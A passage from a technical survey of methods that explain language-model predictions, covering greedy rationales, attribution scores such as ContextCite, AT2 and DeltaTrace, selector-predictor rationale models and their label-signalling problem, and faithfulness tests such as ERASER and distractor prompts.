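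Since integrated gradients add up to the change in output, one could try to calculate from them how many tokens are enough, without running the model again. Carter and colleagues did this with 422 networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. They added up the scores until the total reached the threshold, but the resulting subsets were often insufficient. Vafa and colleagues later compared greedy rationalization with gradient and attention scores on sequence models.

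Researchers still often select a fixed number of tokens to test the scores themselves. For example, the "recovery" test in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces all but the $K$ highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measures how much of the prediction's probability remains.

### What a rationale leaves out

Zhao and Shan object that greedy rationalization marks each token only as important or not. They say this makes it hard to judge whether one rationale is more faithful than another.

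The first part of the objection is right. In the Supreme Court sentence, "Court" may have raised the probability of "constitutionality" ten times as much as "challenge" did, but the rationale includes both words without distinguishing them. It also leaves out "rejected", whether that word contributed slightly or not at all. A map of scores shows these differences because it gives every token in the context its own score.

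A more important difference is that scores can be negative, which shows that a token counts against the prediction. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's notes, and one line counts strongly against that diagnosis. A doctor would want to see that line, but a rationale will nearly always omit it because including it makes the prediction harder to preserve. Carter and colleagues found that the first words backward selection removed from a review generally counted against the decision. Attention weights and the sizes of gradients are never negative, so they can't show which tokens count against a prediction.

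A rationale can be slightly less binary than Zhao and Shan suggest. The order in which the search adds or removes tokens ranks them within the rationale, and Carter and colleagues shade the words in their subsets by this order. The ranking doesn't show the size of each word's effect, and the rationale still omits evidence against the prediction.

The main reply to the objection is that a rationale is a definite claim that its tokens alone produce the prediction, and anyone who can run the model can check this in one run. A map of scores includes no such claim. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the dark words are enough to produce the prediction, and the beer reviews show how often they aren't, although a reader who sees four dark words will probably assume they are.

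Importance scores can make checkable claims. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution method faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, to within a stated tolerance. Leave-one-out scores meet this condition perfectly for single removals, because each score is the measured effect of removing that token. Shapley values do worse in the two-token cases. If read as predictions, they imply that removing one token halves the output, but the removal leaves the output unchanged for Rome and reduces it to zero for mustard.

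Zhao and Shan's method, ReAGent, includes a rough test of sufficiency. It updates its scores until replacing the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens leaves the original prediction among the model's top three. The remaining 30% are therefore close to a rationale, though usually a long one, and the test is looser because the prediction only has to stay in the top three.

### ContextCite and AT2

In ContextCite, a method for language models that answer questions about documents, each score is a prediction about removal. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, usually score sentences of the context, and they explain whole sentences of the answer, although the method also works for a single token. It has three steps:

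1. Remove each sentence of the context with probability one half, and compute the probability $p$ of the original answer. Repeat this with, say, 32 random selections.
2. Convert each probability to $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, unlike a probability.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts $g$ from which sentences are present.

If $v_k$ records which sentences were present in selection $k$ (1 if present, 0 if not), the fit minimises

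$$\sum_{k}\left(g_k - b - w \cdot v_k\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The weights $w_i$ are the scores. The second term, known as the LASSO penalty, sets most of them to exactly zero. Without this penalty, 32 measurements could determine the weights of at most 31 sentences. The penalty allows for more sentences as long as only a few of them matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found is usually the case. In one example, Llama-3-8B used a 98-sentence text to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and removing both had about the same effect, on the converted scale, as the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

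Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They measured how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing new random sets of sentences. With 32 runs of the model, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, semantic similarity and leaving out one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may fail on another.

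The 32 runs are a substantial cost for a system that explains every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduced it with a successor called AT2. They had noticed that some attention heads are much more informative than others. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, one head concentrated on the three distances in the report, while others attended to words that seemed unrelated. AT2 therefore replaces the plain average over heads with a weighted sum:

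$$a_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_i^{(\ell,h)}.$$

AT2 learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ per head so that the scores best predict the effects of random removals. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one run. After about 2,000 answers, AT2's total computation, including training, falls below that of ContextCite at 32 runs per answer.

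In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model to each answer using many removals. It clearly beat plain averages of attention, including on Phi, where those averages were poor. Training AT2 on a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as training it on the task being tested. AT2 also worked on a small reasoning model, where it scored how much parts of the model's written reasoning influenced the final answer. It requires access to the attention weights, which commercial models don't provide.

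Neither method solves the problem of repeated evidence, because both learn from removals. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether scores based on removal can identify the source of a claim in an answer. It measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving one passage out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models. ContextCite, with 64 removals per claim, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than guessing. The paper's explanation is that another passage or the model's memory can often supply the same claim.

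### The newest scoring methods

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is the strongest candidate among the methods of 2026. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the full context and once with every context token under study replaced by the end-of-text token. It then divides the difference in the response's log probability, $\Delta F$, among the context tokens.

To do this, the method works backwards through the network as a gradient calculation would, but with a different slope at each step. A gradient uses the slope at a single point. DeltaTrace uses the actual change between the two runs,

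$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta a} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0},$$

where $a$ is the input to an operation, $h$ is its output, and 0 and 1 stand for the run with replaced tokens and the run with the full context. If two inputs to a multiplication change together, the method splits their joint effect equally. The resulting scores add up to exactly $\Delta F$, and their signs separate tokens that support the response from tokens that oppose it. The equal split also means that DeltaTrace would give one half to each token in both two-token cases, if the network computed the simple formulas above.

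Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. When they masked the highest-scoring tokens first, the response's probability fell fastest with DeltaTrace on 10 of the 13 tasks. On 48 questions that require several facts, the 30% of the text that DeltaTrace ranked highest contained every supporting fact 85% of the time, compared with 75% for FlashTrace, another recent method, and 88% for the older AttnLRP. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 96% for DeltaTrace and 58% for FlashTrace.

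These comparisons don't include ContextCite or AT2, so it remains open whether DeltaTrace is better than either. Pramanik and colleagues did compare HETA with ContextCite, and report a large advantage for HETA. But HETA scores up to 5.10 on one of their main measures, although by their own definition a method with only non-negative importance scores, like HETA, cannot exceed 1. This makes the result hard to interpret.

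The masking test also measures whether the top tokens are necessary together, since a ranking does well if the prediction disappears quickly without them. Those tokens may still not be sufficient on their own, as the word "not" in the soup example shows.

### How close sparse scores come to a rationale

Most of ContextCite's weights are zero, so its output looks a lot like a rationale, and its linear model can also predict one. To do this, one starts from the constant $b$ and adds the sentences' weights, largest first, until the total reaches the value that counts as sufficient. As with the perceptron, this gives the smallest sufficient subset. Carter and colleagues prove that backward selection finds a subset of the same kind.

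The constant in the linear model is needed to distinguish the two cases. A linear model fitted to each two-token case has weights of one half in both, but its constant is ¼ for Rome and −¼ for mustard. The predicted output from a single token is therefore ¾ for Rome and ¼ for mustard. With a threshold of one half, the model correctly predicts a rationale of one token for Rome and two for mustard. ContextCite calculates the constant but returns only the weights, so its users don't see this difference.

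A more serious difficulty is that the linear model is fitted to contexts with about half their sentences removed. With 98 sentences, a random selection keeps about 49 and almost never fewer than 30. A rationale might keep two, and the fit provides little evidence of how the language model behaves with so little text. The tests of ContextCite's scores don't cover this case either, since they remove a few sentences or about half.

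Cohen-Wang and colleagues did run the model on only the highest-scoring sentences, but for a different purpose. They had Llama-3-8B answer questions again from 2 to 16 of these sentences, and its answers became more accurate on average. Its answers to at least some questions must therefore have changed, so for those questions the selected sentences were not sufficient for the original answer.

Anyone who wants a rationale from ContextCite or AT2 should therefore run the model on the selected sentences and check whether the original answer is still the most probable. If it isn't, they can add the next sentence in the ranking and repeat until it is. The resulting set of sentences will be sufficient, and a pruning pass can then remove any duplicates.

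## One rationale per prediction or one per text

A classifier makes one prediction per text, so it needs only one rationale. One part of the model can therefore select the words that form the rationale, and another can predict the label from those words alone. A language model makes a prediction at every token, so this design does not work for it.

### A selector and a predictor

Lei and colleagues trained two networks together. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. Drawing from these probabilities produces a list $z$ of ones and zeros, one for each word. The predictor receives only the kept words and outputs, for example, a rating. For a text $x$ with the correct rating $y$, the cost is

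$$\|\mathrm{pred}(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the predictor's error, the second penalizes each kept word, and the third penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases. Keeping a single phrase in the middle of a review takes two switches, while keeping three scattered words takes six.

The selector either keeps or drops each word, so it can't be trained with an ordinary gradient. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few selections for each text and make the ones with a low training loss more probable.

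"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" tests the method on about 1,000 beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences that describe each aspect of the beer. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences about appearance. A comparison model that chose words by attention reached 80.6%. The selector learned to do this from the ratings, without training on the marked sentences.

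### Why this fails for a language model

Vafa and colleagues write the usual objective for classifiers as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S \sim q(S \mid x,y)}\left[\log p(y \mid x_S) - \lambda |S|\right],$$

where $q$ is the selector, $p$ is the predictor and $\lambda$ is the penalty per word. The objective only makes sense if the predictor receives nothing but the words in $S$. For one label per text, deleting the other words ensures this.

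A language model would need a different $S$ at each position, but during training it computes all its predictions for a text in one pass, from shared internal representations. For example, if the rationale for "flooded" in "The river bank flooded, so they closed the" contains "river" and "bank", the model's representation of "bank" will contain information about "river". A later prediction whose rationale contains "bank" but not "river" will still benefit from "river", because it reuses the same representation.

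The leak disappears if the model computes each prediction separately, but a transformer then needs on the order of $T^3$ operations for a text of $T$ tokens instead of $T^2$. For a thousand tokens, that is a billion instead of a million, and training would require this extra computation for every text. Greedy rationalization also runs the model separately for each prediction, but only for the predictions that someone wants explained.

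### The best selector is deterministic

The two settings are more similar than they appear. Lei and colleagues' selector makes random choices, but Vafa and colleagues prove that, for any fixed predictor, the best selector always makes the same choice for the same text and label.

The proof needs only the fact that an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Let $g(x,y,S) = \log p(y \mid x_S) - \lambda|S|$ be the score of a selection. Then

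$$\mathbb{E}_{S \sim q}\left[g(x,y,S)\right] \leq \max_S\, g(x,y,S),$$

and a selector that always picks the highest-scoring $S$ reaches the maximum. If one selection scores −0.3 and another −0.5, choosing each half the time gives −0.4, so it is better to always choose the first. When two selections tie for the best score, mixing them does no harm, but it doesn't help either.

The best selector therefore minimises $\lambda|S| - \log p(y \mid x_S)$ separately for each text, a trade-off that Vafa and colleagues replaced with a hard constraint. A trained selector approximates the minimising $S$ in one pass, without a search.

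The theorem assumes that the selector has access to the label. This is harmless when the label is a prediction that an existing model has already made. But when the selector and predictor learn together, the selector can pass the label to the predictor.

### Signalling through the selection

Popular methods that train the selector and predictor together let the selector encode the prediction in its choice of words, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* The predictor can then be right even if the words themselves are irrelevant.

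*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a medical example. A selector uses a patient's full record to infer whether the patient has pneumonia or a cold. It selects the patient's height for pneumonia and the hair colour for a cold. The predictor learns to predict pneumonia whenever it receives a height. It is as accurate as a model with the full record, and each rationale is a single entry, so the objective rewards this solution highly. But a doctor who reads the rationale sees only a height or a hair colour, and can't tell which entries in the record the diagnosis was based on.

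Puli and colleagues report that this happened in Jethani and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits. Some methods selected a single black background pixel, and the predictor identified the digit from that pixel's position more than 90% of the time.

Puli and colleagues define encoding as a difference between two probabilities. A selection $S$ with the values $a$ encodes the label if

$$p(y \mid x_S = a,\ \text{the selector chose } S) \neq p(y \mid x_S = a).$$

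If half the patients have pneumonia, learning that a patient is 178 cm tall leaves the probability of pneumonia at about 0.5. Learning that the selector chose to show the height raises that probability to nearly 1. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses almost the same condition to define "label leakage".

Encoding is harder to notice when the selected word looks relevant. Puli and colleagues give the example of the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then select "terrible" because that word is the stronger sign of a negative review. Most readers would accept "terrible" as the reason, although it describes the reviewer's day.

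### Training the predictor separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separate the two networks in a method called FRESH. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score the words of each text by that classifier's attention or gradients, and keep a fixed share with the highest scores.
3. Train a second classifier from scratch on the kept words only.

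The second classifier makes the final predictions. Jain and colleagues compared it with the joint method of Lei and colleagues on five datasets, giving both the same share of each text. The measure is the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is at most 1. For each method, the table gives the better of its results for single phrases and for scattered words:

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | Separate training |
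|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Separate training was also more stable. On the sentences from film reviews, the joint method's score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random starting point.

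The method guarantees that the second classifier receives only the kept words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the first two steps selected those words, or how the second classifier uses them.

Separate training does not rule out signalling either. In joint training, the selector gets better results by developing a code that the predictor can use. Separate training removes this incentive, but the first classifier still processes the whole text, and its scores may happen to be higher for full stops in positive reviews and for commas in negative ones. The second classifier would learn this pattern because it trains on these selections.

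A predictor trained on random subsets of words can't learn a code in which the choice of words signals the label, because that choice carries no information about the label in its training data. Jethani and colleagues use such a predictor to evaluate selections. Word dropout also trains a language model on random subsets, so greedy rationalization is protected against arbitrary codes too.

A rationale can also omit an input that determines which other inputs matter. In another of Puli and colleagues' examples, the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with a probability of 0.9. If $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with a probability of 0.9. If a predictor receives only $a = 1$, $c$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability that the label is 1 is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5, or 0.7, which makes 1 the most probable label. When $a$ and $c$ are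 1 and $b$ is 0, a search for the smallest sufficient subset can therefore return $a$ alone, although $a$ matters only because of $c$. In medicine, $c$ might be a blood test that determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is informative. A rationale that contains only the scan would not show why the scan was relevant.

Another remedy is to train a third network to predict the label from the words that the selector left out, and to penalise the selector when that network succeeds. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* attributes this idea to Yu and colleagues (2019). The penalty would catch the selector that shows only the patient's height, because the symptoms are still among the unselected entries. But it would miss the selector in the coin-flip example, because once $a$ is removed and $c$ is 1, the other two inputs carry no information about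 the label. Puli and colleagues prove that evaluations based on the unselected inputs give this selector a perfect score.

### Selectors and predictors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps the design but changes how the networks learn. Joint training often gets stuck in interlocking: if the selector starts with poor choices, the predictor adapts to them, and training no longer pushes the selector to change. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, avoid this with a genetic algorithm. They create many selectors, train a new predictor for each one while keeping the selector fixed, and combine and mutate the selectors that do best. They object that Jain and colleagues choose the words by importance scores and that nothing the second classifier learns can improve the selection.

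However, their own method again gives the selector an incentive to signal the diagnosis through its choice of what to show. A selector that shows the patient's height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold would do very well, because each new predictor would learn this code from scratch.

More powerful networks have made the problem worse. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, ran Lei and colleagues' method on the aroma ratings of beers and compared the words it selected with those people had marked. The F1 score was 41.8 out of 100 with a small recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. For 48% of the test reviews, BERT's prediction was correct even though the rationale contained less than a fifth of the marked words and was at least 30% punctuation, articles, prepositions and the like.

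We would expect signalling to produce correct predictions from punctuation. Yuan and colleagues instead explain them by saying that BERT mixes so much context into each token's representation that the selector can hardly tell the tokens apart. Both explanations may be true. Their remedy uses the early layers of a pre-trained model as the selector and the later layers as the predictor. During training, it also compares the predictions with those made from the full text. It raised the F1 score by up to 17 points over earlier methods that use pre-trained models.

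*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still minimises a prediction error plus a penalty on the selection, and adds guidance from a teacher model that has already learned to select. A student that imitates a teacher may also learn any code the teacher uses.

*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) reduces the incentive to signal by training its extractor on a different task, which is to identify the sentences of a report that are evidence for particular features of the case. A separate classifier then makes the prediction. In one version, the classifier receives only the extracted sentences. In another, it also receives the full report, so Jain and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds, because the classifier can use any part of the report.

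### From tokens to words and sentences

People who read a language model's answer usually want to know where a word, a sentence or the whole answer came from, and rarely ask about a single token.

For words that consist of several tokens, Vafa and colleagues take the union of the tokens' rationales. Suppose a model translates "Der Schlosser kommt" and writes "locksmith" as two tokens, "lock" and "smith". The rationale for "lock" might contain "Schlosser", and the one for "smith" might contain "lock". The union then includes "Schlosser", which is useful, and "lock", which is part of the word being explained.

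Unions work less well for longer passages. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a rationale of seven tokens, the union can contain up to 140 tokens. It may be longer than necessary, because one token's rationale might contain the first mention of a name and another's the second, even if either would do for both. The union may also be insufficient, because it adds many tokens to each rationale, and adding tokens to a sufficient subset can change the prediction, as "not" did in the soup example.

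It is safer to test the passage directly. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the answer. A subset $S$ of the prompt is sufficient for the whole answer if, for every $i$,

$$\underset{y'}{\arg\max}\ p(y' \mid x_S, y_{<i}) = y_i.$$

One run of the model checks all $n$ conditions. But the test is strict, because a subset fails if the model would write "Tokyo is the capital" instead of "The capital is Tokyo". ContextCite avoids this by measuring the probability of the original wording, but that probability doesn't include paraphrases.

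In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) test whether selected sentences of the prompt are enough to recover the meaning of a sentence in the model's original response. They give the language model only the selected sentences, let it write a new response, and use a second model to judge whether the new response implies the original sentence. They then repeat the test with only the rest of the prompt.

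Their method for selecting sentences is a small network that learns from a language model's prompts and responses, so it also works for commercial models that return only text. Training takes about 20,000 queries to the language model, and after that each explanation takes none. They tested it on short biographies that two models had written from lists of facts:

| Model | Sentences chosen by | Only these sentences kept | These sentences removed |
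|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained network | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chance | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Trained network | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Chance | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The scores run from 0 (the new response contradicts the original sentence) to 1 (the new response implies the original sentence). The trained network clearly does better than chance, but the new response often implies the original sentence even without the selected text. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory.

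The scoring may also contribute. The judge can normally answer that a text neither implies nor contradicts a sentence, but Rezaee and colleagues exclude this option. A biography that omits a fact is therefore forced towards "implies" or "contradicts", so a score of 0.51 doesn't mean that half the content survived. The trained network also selects sentences without running the language model on them, so anyone who wants a sufficient set still has to run the model on the selection to check it.

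### When the model writes out its reasoning first

Suppose someone asks a model, "Pens come in packs of three for £2. How much do 12 pens cost?" The model writes "12 pens make 4 packs. 4 × 2 = 8. The answer is £" and then predicts "8". The rationale for the final "8" may consist of the earlier "8" and the pound sign before the prediction. This rationale is correct, but it contains nothing from the question.

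To trace a prediction back to the question, one also has to explain the tokens in its rationale. The earlier "8" probably depends on "4", "×", "2" and "=". The "4" depends on "12" and "three", which are in the question, and the "2" depends on "£2". This process always ends, because a rationale contains only tokens that come before the token it explains.

Every rationale includes the last token of the context by default. Following that token back leads to the one before it, and so on through the entire text. It is therefore better to follow only the tokens that the search selected, and to follow the last token only if replacing it with a similar one changes the prediction.

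Even then, the parts of the question found in this way may not be enough to produce the answer. Each step was explained while the model could still see its own earlier text, and a model that receives only "three", "£2", "12" and "cost" may reason differently. The direct test is to give the model only those parts, let it write new reasoning, and see whether it reaches the same answer. If the model samples its tokens, the test must be run several times.

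In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured which tokens of written reasoning are necessary for the answer and which are sufficient. They used 100 solutions to competition mathematics problems and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They changed the model's internal states rather than deleting text. A token's necessity is the fall in the log probability of the correct answer when they set the token's internal state to zero. Its sufficiency is the rise in that log probability when they run the model without reasoning and copy that one state into the last position.

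The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The top 30% of tokens for necessity and the top 30% for sufficiency had an overlap of 0.28. If this is the share of tokens the two groups have in common, two random rankings would give about 0.30. Both rankings were still informative, since keeping the most necessary tokens preserved the answer better than keeping random ones, and copying in the most sufficient tokens recovered more of the answer's probability than copying in random ones.

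The result supports treating the two properties separately, but it doesn't directly measure rationales. Zhao and colleagues test one token at a time, whereas a rationale can consist of several tokens that are sufficient only together. They also measure the probability of the correct answer, which may not be the model's answer. A token's internal state also contains information from earlier text, as the state at "bank" did from "river". The state at the "8" in "4 × 2 = 8" may encode the whole calculation, so a high sufficiency score for that state doesn't show that the written "8" would be enough on its own.

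## Testing whether a rationale is faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. They insist on keeping the two standards separate because an explanation can meet either one without meeting the other.

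Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with two components. One makes the prediction, and the other, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates an explanation. The second component learns to write what people would write, but its text need not reflect how the first component made the prediction. They worry that a judge who receives such an explanation with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

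A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose a classifier of film reviews has learned only to count exclamation marks. A rationale that highlights the exclamation marks in a review is faithful, but hardly anyone would accept them as a reason to call the review positive.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Correct answers don't help either, because they show what the model should do, and a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one.

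Even an explanation that helps its users may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and so make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the predictions.

Testing faithfulness is hard because researchers haven't agreed on a definition of a model's "reasoning process". They instead test properties that they think a faithful explanation should have. One is stability, which means that similar inputs should have similar explanations if the model treats them alike. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes several tests of this kind. A correct rationale could still fail them. In the Marco example, a small change in wording might switch the rationale from one mention of Rome to the other,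 and both would be correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or input, instead of looking for one counterexample and rejecting the method. Six years later, Sun still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

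### The ERASER scores

The most common tests remove part of the text and measure the effect. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer, and proposed two scores for faithfulness. If $m(x)$ is the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the text $x$, and $r$ is the rationale, then

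$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for a whole review, 0.8 for the rationale alone and 0.3 for the review without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. Confusingly, a good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the score measures how much the probability drops when the model is given only the rationale.

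For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens as rationales and average the results. They also measure agreement with the passages that people marked, on a scale where 1 means that every marked token ranks above every unmarked one. These are the results for a classifier of film reviews that was right about 97% of the time:

| Order of the tokens | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
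|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, and LIME's plausibility was barely above chance, but removing LIME's top words had the largest effect on the prediction.

DeYoung and colleagues did not compute these scores for models with a selector and a predictor, which they considered faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg rightly warn against exempting any design from testing in this way, since a selector can signal pneumonia to the predictor by showing it the patient's height.

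Sufficiency is also unhelpful for testing greedy rationalization. The search stops only when the rationale is sufficient, so Vafa and colleagues point out that all their rationales pass by definition. The ERASER score could still vary, because the predicted token can remain the most likely even when its probability falls. In the "Tokyo" example, the score would be 0.60. But longer rationales usually preserve more of the probability, so ranking methods by this score would favour those that select too much.

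Comprehensiveness, by contrast, can be close to zero for a correct rationale when the context repeats the evidence, as with the two mentions of Rome.

Both scores also depend on how the model handles fragments. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this by wrapping an ordinary classifier. A second network detects whether the input is a complete text, a rationale alone or a text without its rationale. Complete texts go to the original classifier. The wrapper outputs a probability of 1 for the predicted label when the input is a rationale alone, and 0 when it is the remaining text.

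On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89. It changed neither the classifier's accuracy on complete reviews nor the explanations. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than any real method scored without it.

Ordinary training also changes how a model responds to fragments, even when nobody has deliberately built such a wrapper, and word dropout is designed to do so. When two models score differently, the cause may therefore be how they handle fragments rather than how good their explanations are. Comparing several methods on the same model is safer. Using a separate evaluator trained on random subsets doesn't fully solve the problem, because Hsia and colleagues also inflated those scores with a simple method that encodes the label in the selection.

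### Distractors in prompts and translations

Vafa and colleagues tested faithfulness with prompts containing text that should be irrelevant to the prediction. They used fifteen templates, each based on a different relationship between words, such as countries and their capitals. In one prompt, a traveller lands in Japan, falls asleep, and mentions a dream about a grandmother in parentheses. The prompt ends with "I was staying in the capital," and GPT-2 predicts "Tokyo". The key word is "Japan", and the sentence in parentheses is a distractor.

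"Rationales for Sequential Predictions" (Vafa et al., 2021) compared greedy rationalization with six ways of ranking tokens by gradients or attention, using 175 prompts that GPT-2 Large completed correctly both with and without a distractor. For each ranking, Vafa et al. added tokens from the top until the model made its original prediction again, so every rationale in the comparison was sufficient for that prediction.

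| Method | Average length in tokens | Length relative to the minimum | Contains the key word | Avoids the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 1.2 | 100% | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 100% | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 99% | 13% |
| Gradient size | 22.5 | 4.1 | 100% | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 99% | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 7.1 | 100% | 12% |
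| Gradient times embedding | 38.0 | 7.4 | 99% | 1% |

Attention rollout traces attention back through the layers to the input. The comparison with the minimum covers only the 40 of the 50 sampled prompts whose minimum rationale had six tokens or fewer. The figure of 1.2 might therefore not hold for predictions that need more context.

All the methods nearly always included the key word, so its presence doesn't distinguish them. They included it because each rationale had to be sufficient for the prediction, and a model is unlikely to predict "Tokyo" without "Japan".

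How often a rationale avoids the distractor depends heavily on the rationale's length. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, 16 of them in the distractor, and a rationale consists of two relevant tokens plus others picked at random. A rationale of seven tokens would avoid the distractor about 5% of the time, and one of 14 tokens about once in 4,000 cases. Greedy rationalization's 43% is far better than chance, but a method with rationales twice as long was very unlikely to match it.

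Words from the distractor appeared in 57% of the greedy rationales. The search may have selected the wrong words, but the model may also use some distractor words when most of the prompt is missing, even though it doesn't need them when the prompt is complete. In that case, the minimum rationale could contain them too. Vafa and colleagues do not report how often minimum rationales contained distractor words, so the test can't distinguish search errors from the model's use of those words when the prompt is incomplete.

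Fine-tuning with word dropout did not put the other methods at a disadvantage. On the original GPT-2, their rationales were even longer, averaging at least 19.5 tokens for each method, and none avoided the distractor more than 8% of the time. Greedy rationalization avoided it 30% of the time.

A second test used a small model that translates German into English. Vafa and colleagues had it translate 1,000 sentences separately, then joined the sentences and their translations at random into 500 pairs. The rationale for a word in one translation should not contain any tokens from the other sentence or its translation, and they counted each one that appeared as a crossover.

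| Method | Crossovers per rationale, source text | Crossovers per rationale, translation | Rationales with a crossover, source text | Rationales with a crossover, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 0.12 | 0.12 | 9% | 2% |
| Gradient size | 0.40 | 0.44 | 6% | 6% |
| Attention, all layers | 0.58 | 0.80 | 8% | 12% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.63 | 2.41 | 9% | 24% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 1.68 | 23% | 14% |
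| Gradient times embedding | 6.25 | 5.57 | 42% | 41% |

Greedy rationalization had the fewest crossovers on average. In the source text, though, rationales based on gradient size were less likely than greedy ones to have any crossover, and those based on attention averaged over all layers were slightly less likely to. Greedy rationalization could still have a lower average than gradient size because its rationales that did cross over contained only about 1.3 foreign source tokens on average, compared with nearly seven for those based on gradient size.

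This test assumes that the second sentence does not affect the model's predictions when both sentences are present. The original translations did not depend on the second sentence, but the search for a rationale runs on the joined text, where it might affect the predictions. If it does, a faithful rationale should contain a crossover, which the test would count as an error.

### The same test with equal lengths

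Zhao and Shan repeated the templated-prompt experiment on a smaller GPT-2. For each prompt, they found the greedy rationale and then took the same number of top-ranked tokens from every other method. This removes the penalty for length, but also the requirement that the other rationales be sufficient, and Zhao and Shan do not report how many were.

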